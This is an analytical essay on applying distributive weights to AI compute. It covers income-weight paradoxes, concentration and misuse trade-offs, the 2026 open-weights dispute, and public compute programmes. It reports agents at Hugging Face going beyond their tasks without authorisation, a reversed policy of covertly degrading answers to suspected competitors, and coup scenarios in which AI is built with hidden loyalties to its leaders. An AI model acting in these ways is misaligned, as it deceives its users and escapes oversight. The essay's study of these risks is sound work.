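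Atkinson's measure also can't distinguish between distributions in which somebody has nothing if $\varepsilon$ is 1 or more, because a single zero reduces the equally-distributed equivalent to zero and raises the index to 1, its maximum. Incomes of $0, $40,000 and $80,000 then have the same index as incomes of $0, $0 and $120,000. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the index is 0.35 for the first set and 0.67 for the second. As with the mean log deviation, this problem matters most for things that many people don't own, such as AI chips.

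Maximin would still rank C first even if B gave the middle person $6 million. It also ranks A, B and doing nothing equally, because none of them helps the poorest person. Some supporters break such ties by comparing how the second-worst-off person fares, then the third, and so on, which puts B above A here.

The sufficiency rule's ranking depends heavily on its threshold. If the threshold is $45,000, the total shortfall is $30,000 under A, $25,000 under B and $28,000 under C, so B is best. If it is $15,000, nobody falls short and the rule ranks all three equally. Some versions count the people below the threshold instead of adding up their shortfalls. At $45,000, such a version counts lifting the middle person over the threshold as an improvement, but not helping the poorest person, who remains below it.

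### The dictator paradox

The standard weight approaches infinity as income approaches zero, so a few very poor people can outweigh everyone else. Hahn and Muller call this the "dictator paradox", because weights meant to promote equity can let a handful of people decide the outcome. The result resembles maximin, except that everyone else keeps some positive weight, so a large enough gain to them could still outweigh a loss to the poorest.

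Hahn and Muller examine the problem using a US proposal to lower the limit for fine particles in the air from 12 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre. Their data cover about 243,000 households in 51 counties where pollution exceeded the new limit. They estimate how many deaths cleaner air would prevent, and value the lower risk more highly for households with higher incomes. They assign every person the same cost for each microgram of improvement. The elasticity is 1.4. The table shows the net benefits in millions of dollars.

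| How the analysis groups incomes | No weights | Weights on benefits and costs | Weights on benefits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each household separately | 394 | −11,600 | 676 |
| Four income groups | 406 | 436 | 513 |
| Two income groups | 425 | 400 | 430 |

The policy passes without weights, fails by $11.6 billion when every household has its own weight, and passes again when the same households are put into four groups. Five households with almost no income account for about $7 billion of the loss, and averaging incomes over a quarter of the sample removes these extremes. Hahn and Muller point out that no theory determines how many groups an analyst should use.

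The loss arises because the weights increase poor households' costs more than their benefits. Hahn and Muller assume that a household with a thousandth of the median income would pay much less than the median household for a lower risk of death, so after weighting, its benefit from a given reduction in risk counts about 126 times as much as the same reduction at the median. It bears the same dollar cost as any other household, but that cost counts about 15,800 times as much. When Hahn and Muller instead divide the costs in proportion to income, the weighted net benefit is $688 million. Adding a minimum charge of only $17 per household a year makes it negative again.

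This also explains why weighting only the benefits, as some environmental justice campaigners might prefer, gives such a different answer. Hahn and Muller argue that anyone who uses weights should apply them to both costs and benefits, and it is hard to see why a poor household's losses should count for less than its gains.

However, the five households may not be as poor as their reported incomes suggest. The policy costs households in the sample about $305 on average. A household with a reported income of $10 can't pay that out of its income, so it must live on savings, loans or help from other people. Its income is then a poor measure of what a dollar is worth to it. Hahn and Muller acknowledge that data on consumption might give less dramatic results. The standard weight also applies only to small changes, not to a cost of thirty times a household's income. So the $11.6 billion loss is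 stronger evidence against applying the formula to raw annual incomes than against weighting in general.

One of OMB's reviewers had raised the same problem of grouping. OMB agreed that the result depends on how finely an analyst divides the population. But it thought the same was true of many other estimates, such as those of health risks, and that this was generally a reason to use the most detailed data available. In the air-pollution case, however, the most detailed data give the least believable answer, so analysts who use detailed data also need a rule for handling extreme incomes.

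Two existing rules limit how large distributive weights can get. The Federal Emergency Management Agency treats every household below the 5th percentile of income as if it were at the 5th percentile. Equitable Growth recommends keeping all weights between 0.2 and 5. The weight reaches 0.2 at an income of about $140,000 and 5 at about $14,000, after taxes and transfers and adjusted for household size, and about 85 percent of American households fall between those incomes. In Hahn and Muller's study, a maximum weight of 5 would keep the weighted costs below $370 million, compared with $12.4 billion without a limit.

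Hahn and Muller think the agency's rule looks arbitrary. Equitable Growth admits that its limits are arbitrary too, but defends them on the grounds that economists know little about the value of money at very high or very low incomes. However, if everyone below $14,000 has the same weight, a policy that takes $100 from somebody with $4,000 and gives it to somebody with $13,000 counts as neutral. Anyone who cares most about extreme poverty will find this hard to accept. Reporting the result with and without the limit would show whether the limit matters for a given policy.

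### Is weighting practicable?

Many economists have also objected that agencies lack the data to use weights. Fifteen former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and former editors of its journal wrote to OMB in 2023 that, in most cases, agencies had neither the experience nor the tools. The journal article *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* also discusses problems with data and modelling.

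The Equitable Growth report is a reply to this objection. Acland wrote it after working on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, so he has practical experience but also a stake in the method. He argues that an analyst doesn't need to know the exact dollar effect on each household. It is enough to have a sample that resembles the affected population and some measure $x_i$ that is proportional to the effect on household $i$. These give a single "population weight":

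$$\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i x_i}$$

The weighted estimate of a cost or benefit is the ordinary estimate multiplied by this number. For a rule on testing cosmetics for asbestos, Acland assumed that companies would pass on their costs through higher prices, so he could use the quantity each household bought as $x_i$.

The benefits of the cosmetics rule had a population weight of 1.40 and the costs to consumers had a weight of 1.96. Both fell on the same group of customers, but the households that paid most were poorer, on average, than those that benefited most. Acland supposes that benefits were $10 million and costs were $9 million. The rule would pass an unweighted test, but with weights the benefits would be $14.0 million and the costs $17.6 million, so it would fail.

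In another case the weights made little difference. A rule to protect workers from heat had benefits of $9.2 billion and costs of $7.8 billion, a ratio of 1.18, which weighting raised to 1.29. Acland had expected a bigger change, but the workers most exposed to heat are not especially poor, and consumers would pay part of the cost through higher prices. The result for teachers in Head Start, an American programme for young children from poor families, surprised him more. Their pay is low, but many live with people who earn much more, so their population weight was only 0.71.

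These cases show that the calculation is feasible, but some results rely on bold assumptions. The cosmetics rule's cost to firm owners had a weight of 1.03, about the same as for people with the median income. Households that own shares directly are much richer, and their weight was only 0.45. The average for all owners is higher because charities, universities and other non-profit organisations own almost 40 percent of American shares. Acland assumes that these organisations benefit the whole population equally, which gives their losses a weight of 2.04. If the benefits went mostly to university graduates, the cost to owners would have a lower weight. The same assumption would affect the results for any policy that reduces the profits of large companies.

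Agencies often have only income brackets, so they must choose a weight for each bracket. Using the weight at the bracket's midpoint underestimates the average weight, because weights rise faster below the midpoint than they fall above it. Equitable Growth suggests averaging the weights at the two ends of the bracket, then averaging the result with the weight at the midpoint. This can give too high a weight when a bracket is wide. For incomes spread evenly between $20,000 and $60,000, with a median of $40,000 and $\eta$ at 1.4, the true average weight is 1.17. The midpoint gives 1.00 and Equitable Growth's method gives 1.30. Counting the midpoint weight twice and the average of the end weights once gives 1.20, which is closer.

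How an analyst treats the poorest households matters much more than such refinements. In Hahn and Muller's data, a dollar spread equally over all households has a weighted value of $185, and the poorest 1 percent account for 98 percent of it. Acland uses the same formula, but in his analysis a dollar spread equally over the American population is worth $2.04. Most of the difference probably comes from his limits on the weights and his adjustments for taxes, transfers and household size. Two agencies that followed these two approaches could not meaningfully compare their totals, which is why Acland thinks agreeing on some set of limits is more important than finding the perfect one.

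A government that can't agree on weights can still compare some policies without them. Hahn and Muller suggest using the marginal value of public funds, which divides what the beneficiaries would pay for a programme by its net cost to the government. Suppose one programme produces 80 cents of benefits for poor households per dollar spent, and another produces $1.60 for better-off households. Choosing the first makes sense only for somebody who values a dollar to the poor households at least twice as much as a dollar to the better-off ones. This method leaves the weight to the person making the decision, but it works only for policies that cost the government money. It is therefore little help in judging a limit on what companies may own, which costs the government very little.

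## Do weights made for income work for power and danger?

Income weights can work for the money that people gain or lose when compute changes hands, but they work badly for the compute itself. The standard weight rises as a person's income falls. If an analyst replaced income with chips in the same formula, people with almost no chips would get enormous weights, even if they were rich, had no use for chips, or planned to use them to attack a hospital.

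### Why chips are not like income

A dollar buys whatever its owner needs most, but a chip is useful only with staff, data and electricity, so equal holdings of compute need not bring equal benefits. Some uses also have a minimum size. Suppose an experiment needs 100 chips at once and a government has 100 to give away. It could give ten to each of ten universities or all 100 to one. A weight that falls as holdings grow favours splitting the chips, but then none of the ten universities could run the experiment.

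Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* notes that better-resourced users also get more out of the same open model, because they have the data and specialists to adapt it. It therefore makes more sense to apply distributive weights to what people gain from compute, such as higher incomes or better health. Gains to the rich founders of a start-up with no chips would then get a low weight, and gains to the patients of a hospital in a poor country would get a high one.

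Compute is also partly a relative good, meaning its worth to one holder depends on how much others have. In his August 2026 manifesto, *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person would have an unfair advantage in court even with the weaker case.

In a hypothetical case, two firms are in court over $1 million, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the compute they spend on the case. With 10 units each, both expect $500,000. If one firm gets 10 more units, its chance rises to two thirds, so it gains about $167,000 and its rival loses the same amount. A cost-benefit analysis that counted only the recipient would record a benefit, although the net gain is zero. If both firms get 10 more units, neither gains anything, but someone has paid for 20 units. Much of the benefit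 of compute, however, doesn't depend on how much others have. For example, a drug developed with it cures patients regardless of how many chips other laboratories have.

Zuckerberg argues that courts would be fairer if everybody had such a lawyer. That would require the lawyers to be about equally good, and his manifesto also says that compute will always be finite. Meta plans to offer everyone a free version and auction extra compute, so that capacity goes to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". But an auction, like an unweighted cost-benefit analysis, ranks uses by what people will pay, which depends on their wealth. A rich litigant could therefore outbid a poor one for the better lawyer.

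A lead in time can matter as much as a larger share. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. In that scenario, open-weights models that were four months behind, as they are now, would trail the leading models by as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT.

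Compute can harm people who hold none of it, whereas an ordinary pay rise does not endanger others. Somebody may use compute to shut down a power grid or take over a government, and the victims may never have used AI. A scheme that weights only the people who gain or lose compute leaves these victims out. An analyst can add them, but income weights still fit badly because they are designed for small changes in money, not for the loss of life or political rights.

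### The case against concentration

Davidson and colleagues observe that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can refuse to cooperate and workers can strike. AI that replaces these people would remove this check on power, and they describe several ways a small group could exploit this.

A head of state could deploy military systems that obey him alone. The head of an AI company could build systems that appear to follow the law but secretly serve him, and instruct each generation of AI to build the same loyalty into the next. Or a few people could keep for themselves an AI far better than anybody else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. By 2030, the largest AI company might be able to run a workforce of between a million and ten billion copies of a system that used computation as efficiently as the human brain. The range is so wide because estimates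 of how much the brain computes differ by a factor of 10,000.

This argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025. The scenarios about loyalty also require governments and armies to hand over important work to it. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading projects, but that might not happen. They report that over twenty groups have trained near-frontier models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* lists other developments that would spread power, such as rapid catch-up by competitors and commercial pressure to sell better models to everyone. Hadshar still considers the problem among the most pressing in the world, despite high uncertainty about its scope.

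Power could also concentrate without a coup. Governments now have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and productive, because citizens pay taxes. Hadshar argues that this reason would disappear if AI companies provided most of the revenue. Elections might continue, but governments would mostly serve those companies. Stead and Hobbs add that wide access might not prevent this, since a developer could offer its AI to almost everyone and still capture almost all of the economic benefit.

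The important quantity in these arguments is the strongest actor's lead over everyone who might stop it. Going from 500 equal holders to 50 would hardly change that lead, but going from two to one could be decisive. Distributive weights cannot reflect this, because they depend on how well off each recipient is, not on how many rivals the strongest actor has left. Indices of chip holdings have a related weakness, because they give the same score to a laboratory whose chief executive alone directs all its AI and a laboratory with a strong independent board if each has 10 percent of the chips.

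### Power that nobody abuses

On the republican view of liberty, people under the power of the strongest actor have a complaint even if that actor never harms anyone. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this view to AI, using the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination. One actor dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other could make.

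A case from 2026 shows how this differs from counting harm. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by Konwinski, describes an Anthropic policy under which a model could give worse answers, without notice, to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers objected and Anthropic reversed course. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. The reversal does not answer that objection, though someone who counts only harm could regard the matter as closed. On Pettit's definition, the researchers are still dominated to some extent, though the outcry suggests that the company could not act with complete impunity.

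Different policies look good if the problem is domination. A law requiring cloud companies to serve all customers on equal terms would reduce their power over those customers without reallocating any chips. Splitting the largest company into five would lower every index of concentration but might achieve less, if switching providers remained expensive and each provider could still cut off customers at will. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, recommends equal-treatment duties, such as non-discrimination and the common-carrier rules that have long applied to American utilities and networks.

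Philosophers who define freedom as the absence of interference, such as Ian Carter, can also object to a company's power, but only to the extent that it makes interference likely. For them, a separate entry for domination would count the same harm twice. Republican philosophers can reply that people who depend on a company's goodwill may avoid criticising it, even if it never threatens them. But an analyst could count this silence as an ordinary harm, without a separate entry for domination. The disagreement remains in cases where nobody interferes and nobody changes their behaviour. For those cases, an analyst could report how many people rely on a supplier that can withdraw access at will, and let readers decide how much that number matters.

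### The case against spreading danger

80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends sharing powerful capabilities among many stakeholders as a check on any one of them, but warns that wide distribution has risks of its own. A short calculation shows why. If each of $n$ holders misuses a capability with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

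With $p$ at 1 percent, the chance is 4.9 percent for 5 holders, 39.5 percent for 50 and 99.3 percent for 500. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and the result also depends on the period it covers. If it is a yearly figure, 5 holders over ten years carry the same risk as 50 holders over one year. Keeping a capability within a small group therefore delays the danger but does not permanently remove it.

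The probability should cover accidents as well as malice, because a well-meaning holder can also be dangerous. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, refers to the incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks without their operators' authorisation.

The formula also assumes that holders act independently, that every misuse does the same harm, and that spreading the capability does not improve defence. The table relaxes the assumptions about independence and defence.

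| Chance of at least one successful misuse | 5 holders | 50 holders | 500 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent holders, 1% each | 4.9% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| Shared cause, 1% each on average | 4.1% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| Independent holders, but defences stop 90% of attempts | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |

In the second row, there is a 10 percent chance that somebody finds an easy way around the model's safeguards. If that happens, each holder misuses the model with probability 10 percent, and otherwise nobody does. The chance of at least one misuse therefore never exceeds 10 percent. But the average number of misuses for 500 holders is still five, as in the first row, because misuses now come in clusters of about fifty. The shared cause leaves the expected damage unchanged if each misuse does separate damage, and reduces it only if one misuse is as bad as fifty.

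The chance of misuse can depend more on who the holders are than on how many there are. Suppose that 495 of the 500 holders are careful, each with a 0.1 percent chance of misuse, and five are reckless, each with a 20 percent chance. The chance of at least one misuse is then 80 percent. Screening out the five reckless holders cuts it to 39 percent, while removing five careful ones would barely change it.

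The assumption that every misuse does equal harm is least plausible when the danger is a seizure of power. A sole holder who misuses a strategic AI might take over a country, whereas one of 500 equal holders would face 499 others with the same advice. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of misusing the AI, and misuse does 1,000 units of damage by a sole holder but 1 unit by one of 500. The expected damage would then be 10 units with one holder and 5 with 500. If the danger is that the AI helps someone make a pathogen, it is reasonable to assume that every misuse is equally bad, which would make 500 holders 500 times as dangerous as one.

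Defence is the most disputed assumption. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies, argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that many teams with open models can find and fix more flaws. Zuckerberg makes the same case for software security. Neither estimates how much defences would improve. Under the formula, defences would have to stop about 99 percent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed for 500 holders to be no more dangerous than 5. That might be possible for software, since one patch can protect millions of machines.

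It is much harder to imagine for biology. In its reply to the letter, Anthropic argues that a capable model might quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic-level virus, while defending against one would take years even in the best case. Zuckerberg acknowledges that there are few precedents for judging this risk. He proposes tighter control of physical materials, faster approval of medicines, and a change of strategy if harmful examples emerge. But the Open Weights letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released. Changing strategy after the first harmful example would therefore leave existing copies of an open model in circulation.

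The two dangers can be combined in a simple model. Suppose that for $n$ equal holders, the expected loss from a seizure of power is $a/n$ and the expected loss from misuse is $bn$. The total is smallest when

$$n = \sqrt{a/b}$$

If $a$ is 100 times $b$, the best number of holders is 10, and if it is 10,000 times $b$, the best number is 100. For equal holders, $1/n$ is also the Herfindahl-Hirschman index written as a fraction, so this model adds a penalty for concentration to a penalty for spread. Nobody has measured either curve, and the real ones may have different shapes. The useful result is that the best number of holders depends on the ratio of the two dangers, which differs from one capability to another.

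Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the algebra. They want nearly all capabilities to be public, but would keep military ones within government, overseen by several bodies. Cyber capabilities would go first to the people who secure critical systems. Employees and auditors would have access to AI that does AI research, so that nobody could use it to build secret loyalties into AI systems. Strategic advice would usually be available to everyone. A weight based only on how little somebody has cannot reproduce this scheme, because it would give the same person equal priority for a strategy adviser and a weapons designer.

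### What the parties to the dispute of 2026 want

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched a very large model, Kimi K3, and published its weights. According to News Anyway, some American officials responded by calling for restrictions on access to Chinese models. The Open Weights letter, dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. It had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Truthout.

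The letter argues that open models create competition, save customers from depending on one provider and avoid having a few closed models as single points of failure. It also calls for governments to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, but proposes no change in who owns most of it. Truthout notes that the signatories include Nvidia and the three leading cloud companies, which supply much of the hardware for running open models. This commercial interest makes the letter better evidence about competition between models than about competition in chips, on which it offers little, though it does not make the arguments wrong.

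Anthropic did not sign, but it disagrees with the letter less than some of its critics claimed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weights models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, so he wants to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Zuckerberg also supports export controls. Both men judge some transfers of compute by who receives it, and would count a gain to certain holders as a loss even if those holders have few chips.

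On 28 July, employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 1,324 signatures. The employees do not ask anyone to slow down now, as the blog thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose comments appear in that post, thinks the letter understates the danger of extinction. Truthout also criticizes the letter, but warns that the companies building these systems could become indispensable to writing the rules for them.

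OpenAI has supported both letters, and they are compatible, since a government could leave today's open models alone while preparing to slow the development of much more capable ones. A slowdown would still affect who holds power. It might give followers time to catch up, or it might preserve the leaders' position if the rules made it harder for newcomers to enter. The outcome would depend on the slowdown's design, which the letter doesn't specify.

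Zuckerberg's manifesto bases safety on a balance of power. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others discuss. He thinks it would be most dangerous for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He wants billions of people to have AI agents that serve their own goals and keep one another in check. He also wants the police, the military and other defenders to have more compute than everybody else, so he is not proposing an equal distribution.

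Goodman objects that the plan would distribute AI without distributing control, because Meta and a few other companies would build the data centres and decide how much capacity goes to people's own goals and how much to AI that improves itself. The manifesto does expect this arrangement, so the objection is convincing on ownership of compute. It is less complete on models, because Meta promises to release some open models and its independent board is to approve the safety criteria for releases, although Zuckerberg remains the company's controlling founder.

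In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), also promises to resist concentrated power and wants democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, to make the key decisions about AI. He adds that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some empowerment for resilience. In a later podcast quoted by News Anyway, he claimed that trading liberty for safety has always been a long-term net loss. These two statements are hard to reconcile if giving people less capable tools reduces their liberty. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports a similar call for people to "deeply control the future". News Anyway notes a tension between these statements and OpenAI's practice of keeping its models proprietary.

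Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his personal view, thinks the balance of power is wrong both in a world where any malicious individual can easily harm millions and in one where a single company or an oligopoly controls the economy. This view fits the calculation above better than a general preference for openness or control does, but it does not specify how many holders a government should aim for.

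Konwinski wants a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, that would let scientists use frontier-scale compute and state-of-the-art models without having to join a private laboratory. He accepts that it could not match the largest laboratories' budgets. He aims to give researchers enough to do important work independently, which is closer to a minimum standard than to equality.

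### Four ways to count power and danger

No published work seems to compare ways to include these concerns in a policy evaluation. The options below adapt methods from elsewhere, and all the numbers are invented.

One option is to subtract a penalty that rises faster than concentration. Suppose the penalty is $k$ times the square of the largest owner's share, where $k$ is the cost assigned to a complete monopoly. Going from 10 to 20 percent then costs $0.03k$, and going from 40 to 50 percent costs $0.09k$. This reflects the view that an increase in concentration does more harm when the largest share is already high. Nobody knows the value of $k$, but an analyst can calculate how high it would have to be for a policy to fail. If a policy brings $500 million in other benefits but raises the largest share from 40 to 50 percent, it fails only if $k$ is more than about $5.6 billion. Ministers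 can at least debate whether avoiding a monopoly is worth that much. The penalty must leave out higher prices if the analysis already counts them, and a government could still reduce it by scrapping the leader's chips.

A hard ceiling rules out some outcomes whatever their benefits. Davidson and colleagues recommend one for armies, under which no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They suggest dividing the AI systems among many officers, or requiring several people to approve orders to a large group of systems. Such a ceiling suits the republican view that benefits to other people do not compensate those who are dominated.

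Critics can object that any ceiling is arbitrary, since a share of 51 percent is hardly worse than one of 49, and that it could forbid the safest option. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a single national AI project might reduce dangerous competition and protect models better from theft. The best reply is that a rule made early is harder to remove. An actor close to dominance will often supply the estimates that justify letting it go further, and it may by then be strong enough to get its way. This is a good argument for ceilings on the control of weapons, where a mistake may be irreversible, but a weaker one for chip ownership, where a given share is much less directly linked to a seizure of power.

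An evaluation can instead include a separate catastrophe term, equal to the change in the probability of a very large loss multiplied by its size. The term should have separate entries for seizure of power and misuse, because a policy can reduce one risk while increasing the other. However, a guess about the probability can outweigh the rest of the evaluation. If the loss is $10 trillion, raising its probability by one in 10,000 cancels out $1 billion of weighted net benefits, and nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely.

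Leaving the term out amounts to assuming that the policy has no effect on the probability. It is better to keep the term separate from the weighted total and publish the break-even figure. Two people who disagree about the danger can then see whether their disagreement affects the choice. If one thinks the policy raises the probability by one in a million and the other by one in 100,000, both should support it. If the second person's estimate is instead one in 1,000, the second should oppose it, and income weights near the usual values are unlikely to reconcile them.

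The last option gives extra weight to access below a threshold, such as the compute a research group needs for a useful experiment. It would support Konwinski's commons and avoid paying for chips that bring no further benefit. But the result depends on how the shortfall is measured. In the example of ten universities that each need 100 chips, giving ten to each and giving 100 to one both reduce the total shortfall from 1,000 chips to 900. The second choice is better because it lets one university run the experiment, but only a rule that counts the universities able to do so ranks it higher.

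A threshold does not account for how compute is distributed above it. Everybody could have enough compute for an experiment while one company had enough to dominate them all. The threshold also has to rise with the frontier when the value of compute depends on how much others have, because an AI lawyer that was good enough last year may lose to a newer one. Supporters can reply that a threshold is meant to address exclusion, and that a ceiling can address dominance. A government could combine the two, but it would need separate thresholds for separate capabilities. Otherwise the extra weight on people below the threshold would favour giving a pathogen-design tool to everybody who lacks one.

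## What do programmes that widen access change, and for whom?

Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public supercomputer, has 5,448 AI chips, about 0.03 percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Adding it to the world total lowers the HHI of chip ownership by about one point, far less than the uncertainty of several hundred points in the HHI estimate. Yet the machine supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026). To judge a programme like this, an analyst needs to know who the users are, what they could have done without it, and who benefits from their work.

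Access can also widen when rich countries share AI or its proceeds with poorer ones, or when developers publish their models' weights or give a dangerous capability to selected users first.

### The weights behind an allocation rule

Every programme with limited capacity turns people away, and its choices imply distributive weights even if nobody wrote any down. Suppose a panel has 1,000 chip-hours left. A hospital would produce £3 of benefit from each hour and a start-up £5. If the panel knows this and chooses the hospital, it is treating £1 of benefit from the hospital as worth at least £1.67 from the start-up. In general, choosing A over B implies

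$$\frac{w_A}{w_B} \geq \frac{b_B}{b_A}$$

where $w$ is the weight and $b$ is the benefit per chip-hour. Economists infer weights from tax systems in a similar way.

The inference fails if the panel was wrong about the benefits. A panel that expected the hospital to produce £6 an hour was trying to get the most benefit from the machine. Recovering the weights therefore requires the panel's own estimates, which programmes rarely publish. None of the programmes states its weights, so the implied weights below are calculated from the published rules.

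### Five public programmes

| Programme | Chips | Share of world compute | Main allocation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (United States) | About 3,800 H100-equivalents | 0.02% | Monthly allocations |
| AI Research Resource (Britain) | 5,448 in Isambard-AI, plus two systems in Cambridge | 0.03% | Peer review and a partial lottery |
| EuroHPC (European Union) | 27,104 in three new machines | 0.17% | Separate routes by size of request, some first come, first served |
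| IndiaAI Mission | 38,231 | Up to 0.24% | Subsidised price |
| CalCompute (California) | None yet | 0 | Undecided |

The chips in the table make up less than 0.5% of world compute, even if every Indian chip counts as an H100. The American figure is the least reliable. It comes from a company blog post, Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, which puts capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion operations a second. The conversion into H100s assumes that this figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI.

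Britain plans to expand its programme at least twentyfold by 2030, but that may not raise its share of world compute. World compute roughly tripled in 2025, and three years of growth at that rate would multiply it by 27.

### Who gets time on the British machines

Britain allocates its chips in GPU hours, with one GPU hour being the use of one chip for one hour. A newcomer can start with the Gateway route, which offers up to 10,000 hours over three months, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UKRI, the government's research funding body. Small and medium-sized firms can get up to 20,000 hours through another route, according to the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026). Sovereign AI, a government scheme for start-ups, offers up to a million hours each to a few companies it considers "strategically significant".

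A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU hours is enough for somebody with no chips to do real research, although OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have used that much in about 20 seconds. A team at the University of Manchester retrained an existing Nvidia weather model to map British air pollution in two days on eight chips, or 384 GPU hours. An award would cover that 26 times over, but not another project from the same university, which used 50,000 hours to build more than 600 models for financial forecasting.

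One Sovereign AI award of a million hours uses as much computing time as 100 full Gateway awards. A government that chooses the Sovereign AI award is acting as though one strategic start-up will produce at least as much weighted benefit as 100 first-time users. That could be right if the start-up's model only works at a large scale. Prima Mente, a company developing a blood test for dementia, received a million hours through the Sovereign AI scheme and used Isambard-AI to train a model with 100 billion parameters, which would not have been possible with any number of separate Gateway awards.

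The government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million hours in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million hours, enough for 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and officials then sorted the proposals into three tiers. Top-tier projects had priority, with a lottery if necessary, and middle-tier projects could win any remaining hours by lottery.

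Whether a lottery gives everybody the same weight depends on what has an equal chance. If each application has the same chance, the expected award for a request of 1.4 million hours is 28 times that for a request of 50,000. The call also set no limit on applications from one organisation, so a university with forty eligible teams could enter many more times than one with two.

Past access also counts, because one of the call's criteria was previous use of AI chips, together with evidence that the research could progress only with more. Suppose reviewers score each of four criteria out of ten and count them equally. If a newcomer gets 2 for previous use and an experienced team gets 8, the newcomer needs two more points than the team on each of the other three to match its total. This is reasonable if experience predicts results. Otherwise, the rule gives lower weight to people because they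 had no chips before, when an access programme is meant to help them.

An earlier route was less strict about this. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* says that applicants for 50,000 to 150,000 hours should already have used a smaller award. Those who hadn't could still apply, but their first month would be a trial, and they would get the remaining hours only after showing that their plans worked.

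Firms also face limits that vary with their size. For feasibility studies and industrial research, the compute award can cover up to 70 percent of a small firm's project costs but only 60 percent of a medium-sized firm's. If benefits are proportional to project costs, the government can pay 17 percent more for the same benefit from the small firm. These limits are a poor substitute for income weights, because they help awards comply with subsidy law and a small firm's owner may be rich.

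None of these routes gives users control over the machine. The government can pause any project's access when national priorities require it. A successful applicant counts as a new holder in an index of use, but an index of control still assigns the whole machine to the government.

### Price subsidies in India

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of more than 100 billion rupees. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) reports that it offers chips for about 65 rupees per hour, well below international prices. Private companies supply at least some of these chips, so part of the subsidy goes to existing owners and shows up only in an index that measures who uses compute.

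A subsidy has an implied weight that is easy to calculate. If an hour costs 100 rupees and the state pays 40, an eligible user will buy it whenever it is worth at least 60 to them. The state is then spending 100 rupees of resources to produce as little as 60 rupees of benefit, which makes sense on these figures alone only if each rupee of that benefit counts as 1.67. For a subsidy that covers a share $s$ of the cost, the weight is

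$$w = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

A consultant whom Singh interviewed said that vouchers typically cover 40 to 60 percent of the price, which gives weights of 1.67 to 2.5. These weights apply only to those who qualify and can pay the rest. Someone who can't afford 40 rupees gets nothing, however useful the hour would be to them.

At a subsidy of 100 percent, the formula has no upper limit, because a user will take a free hour for any benefit, however small. A panel must then choose who gets the subsidy. An unnamed source in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* says that companies building foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) get the full subsidy, while other work gets 40 percent. India's Press Information Bureau reports that the IndiaAI Mission received more than 500 proposals and selected 12 start-ups in its first two phases.

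The money has gone to very few recipients. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reports that the developer Sarvam secured 4,096 H100s and a subsidy of 987 million rupees. Total payments under the scheme were about 1,119 million rupees around that time. If the total includes Sarvam's subsidy in full, Sarvam received 88 percent of the money, and the HHI of subsidies was at least 7,780. Yet Sarvam had only about 12 percent of the 34,000 chips then allocated. An analyst who counted chips would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about how widely the programme spread its help from one who counted rupees.

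Government entities were the IndiaAI Mission's main recipients by number of projects. New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) quotes a minister's figures showing that 78 of the 190 projects were with government entities and 46 with start-ups and small firms.

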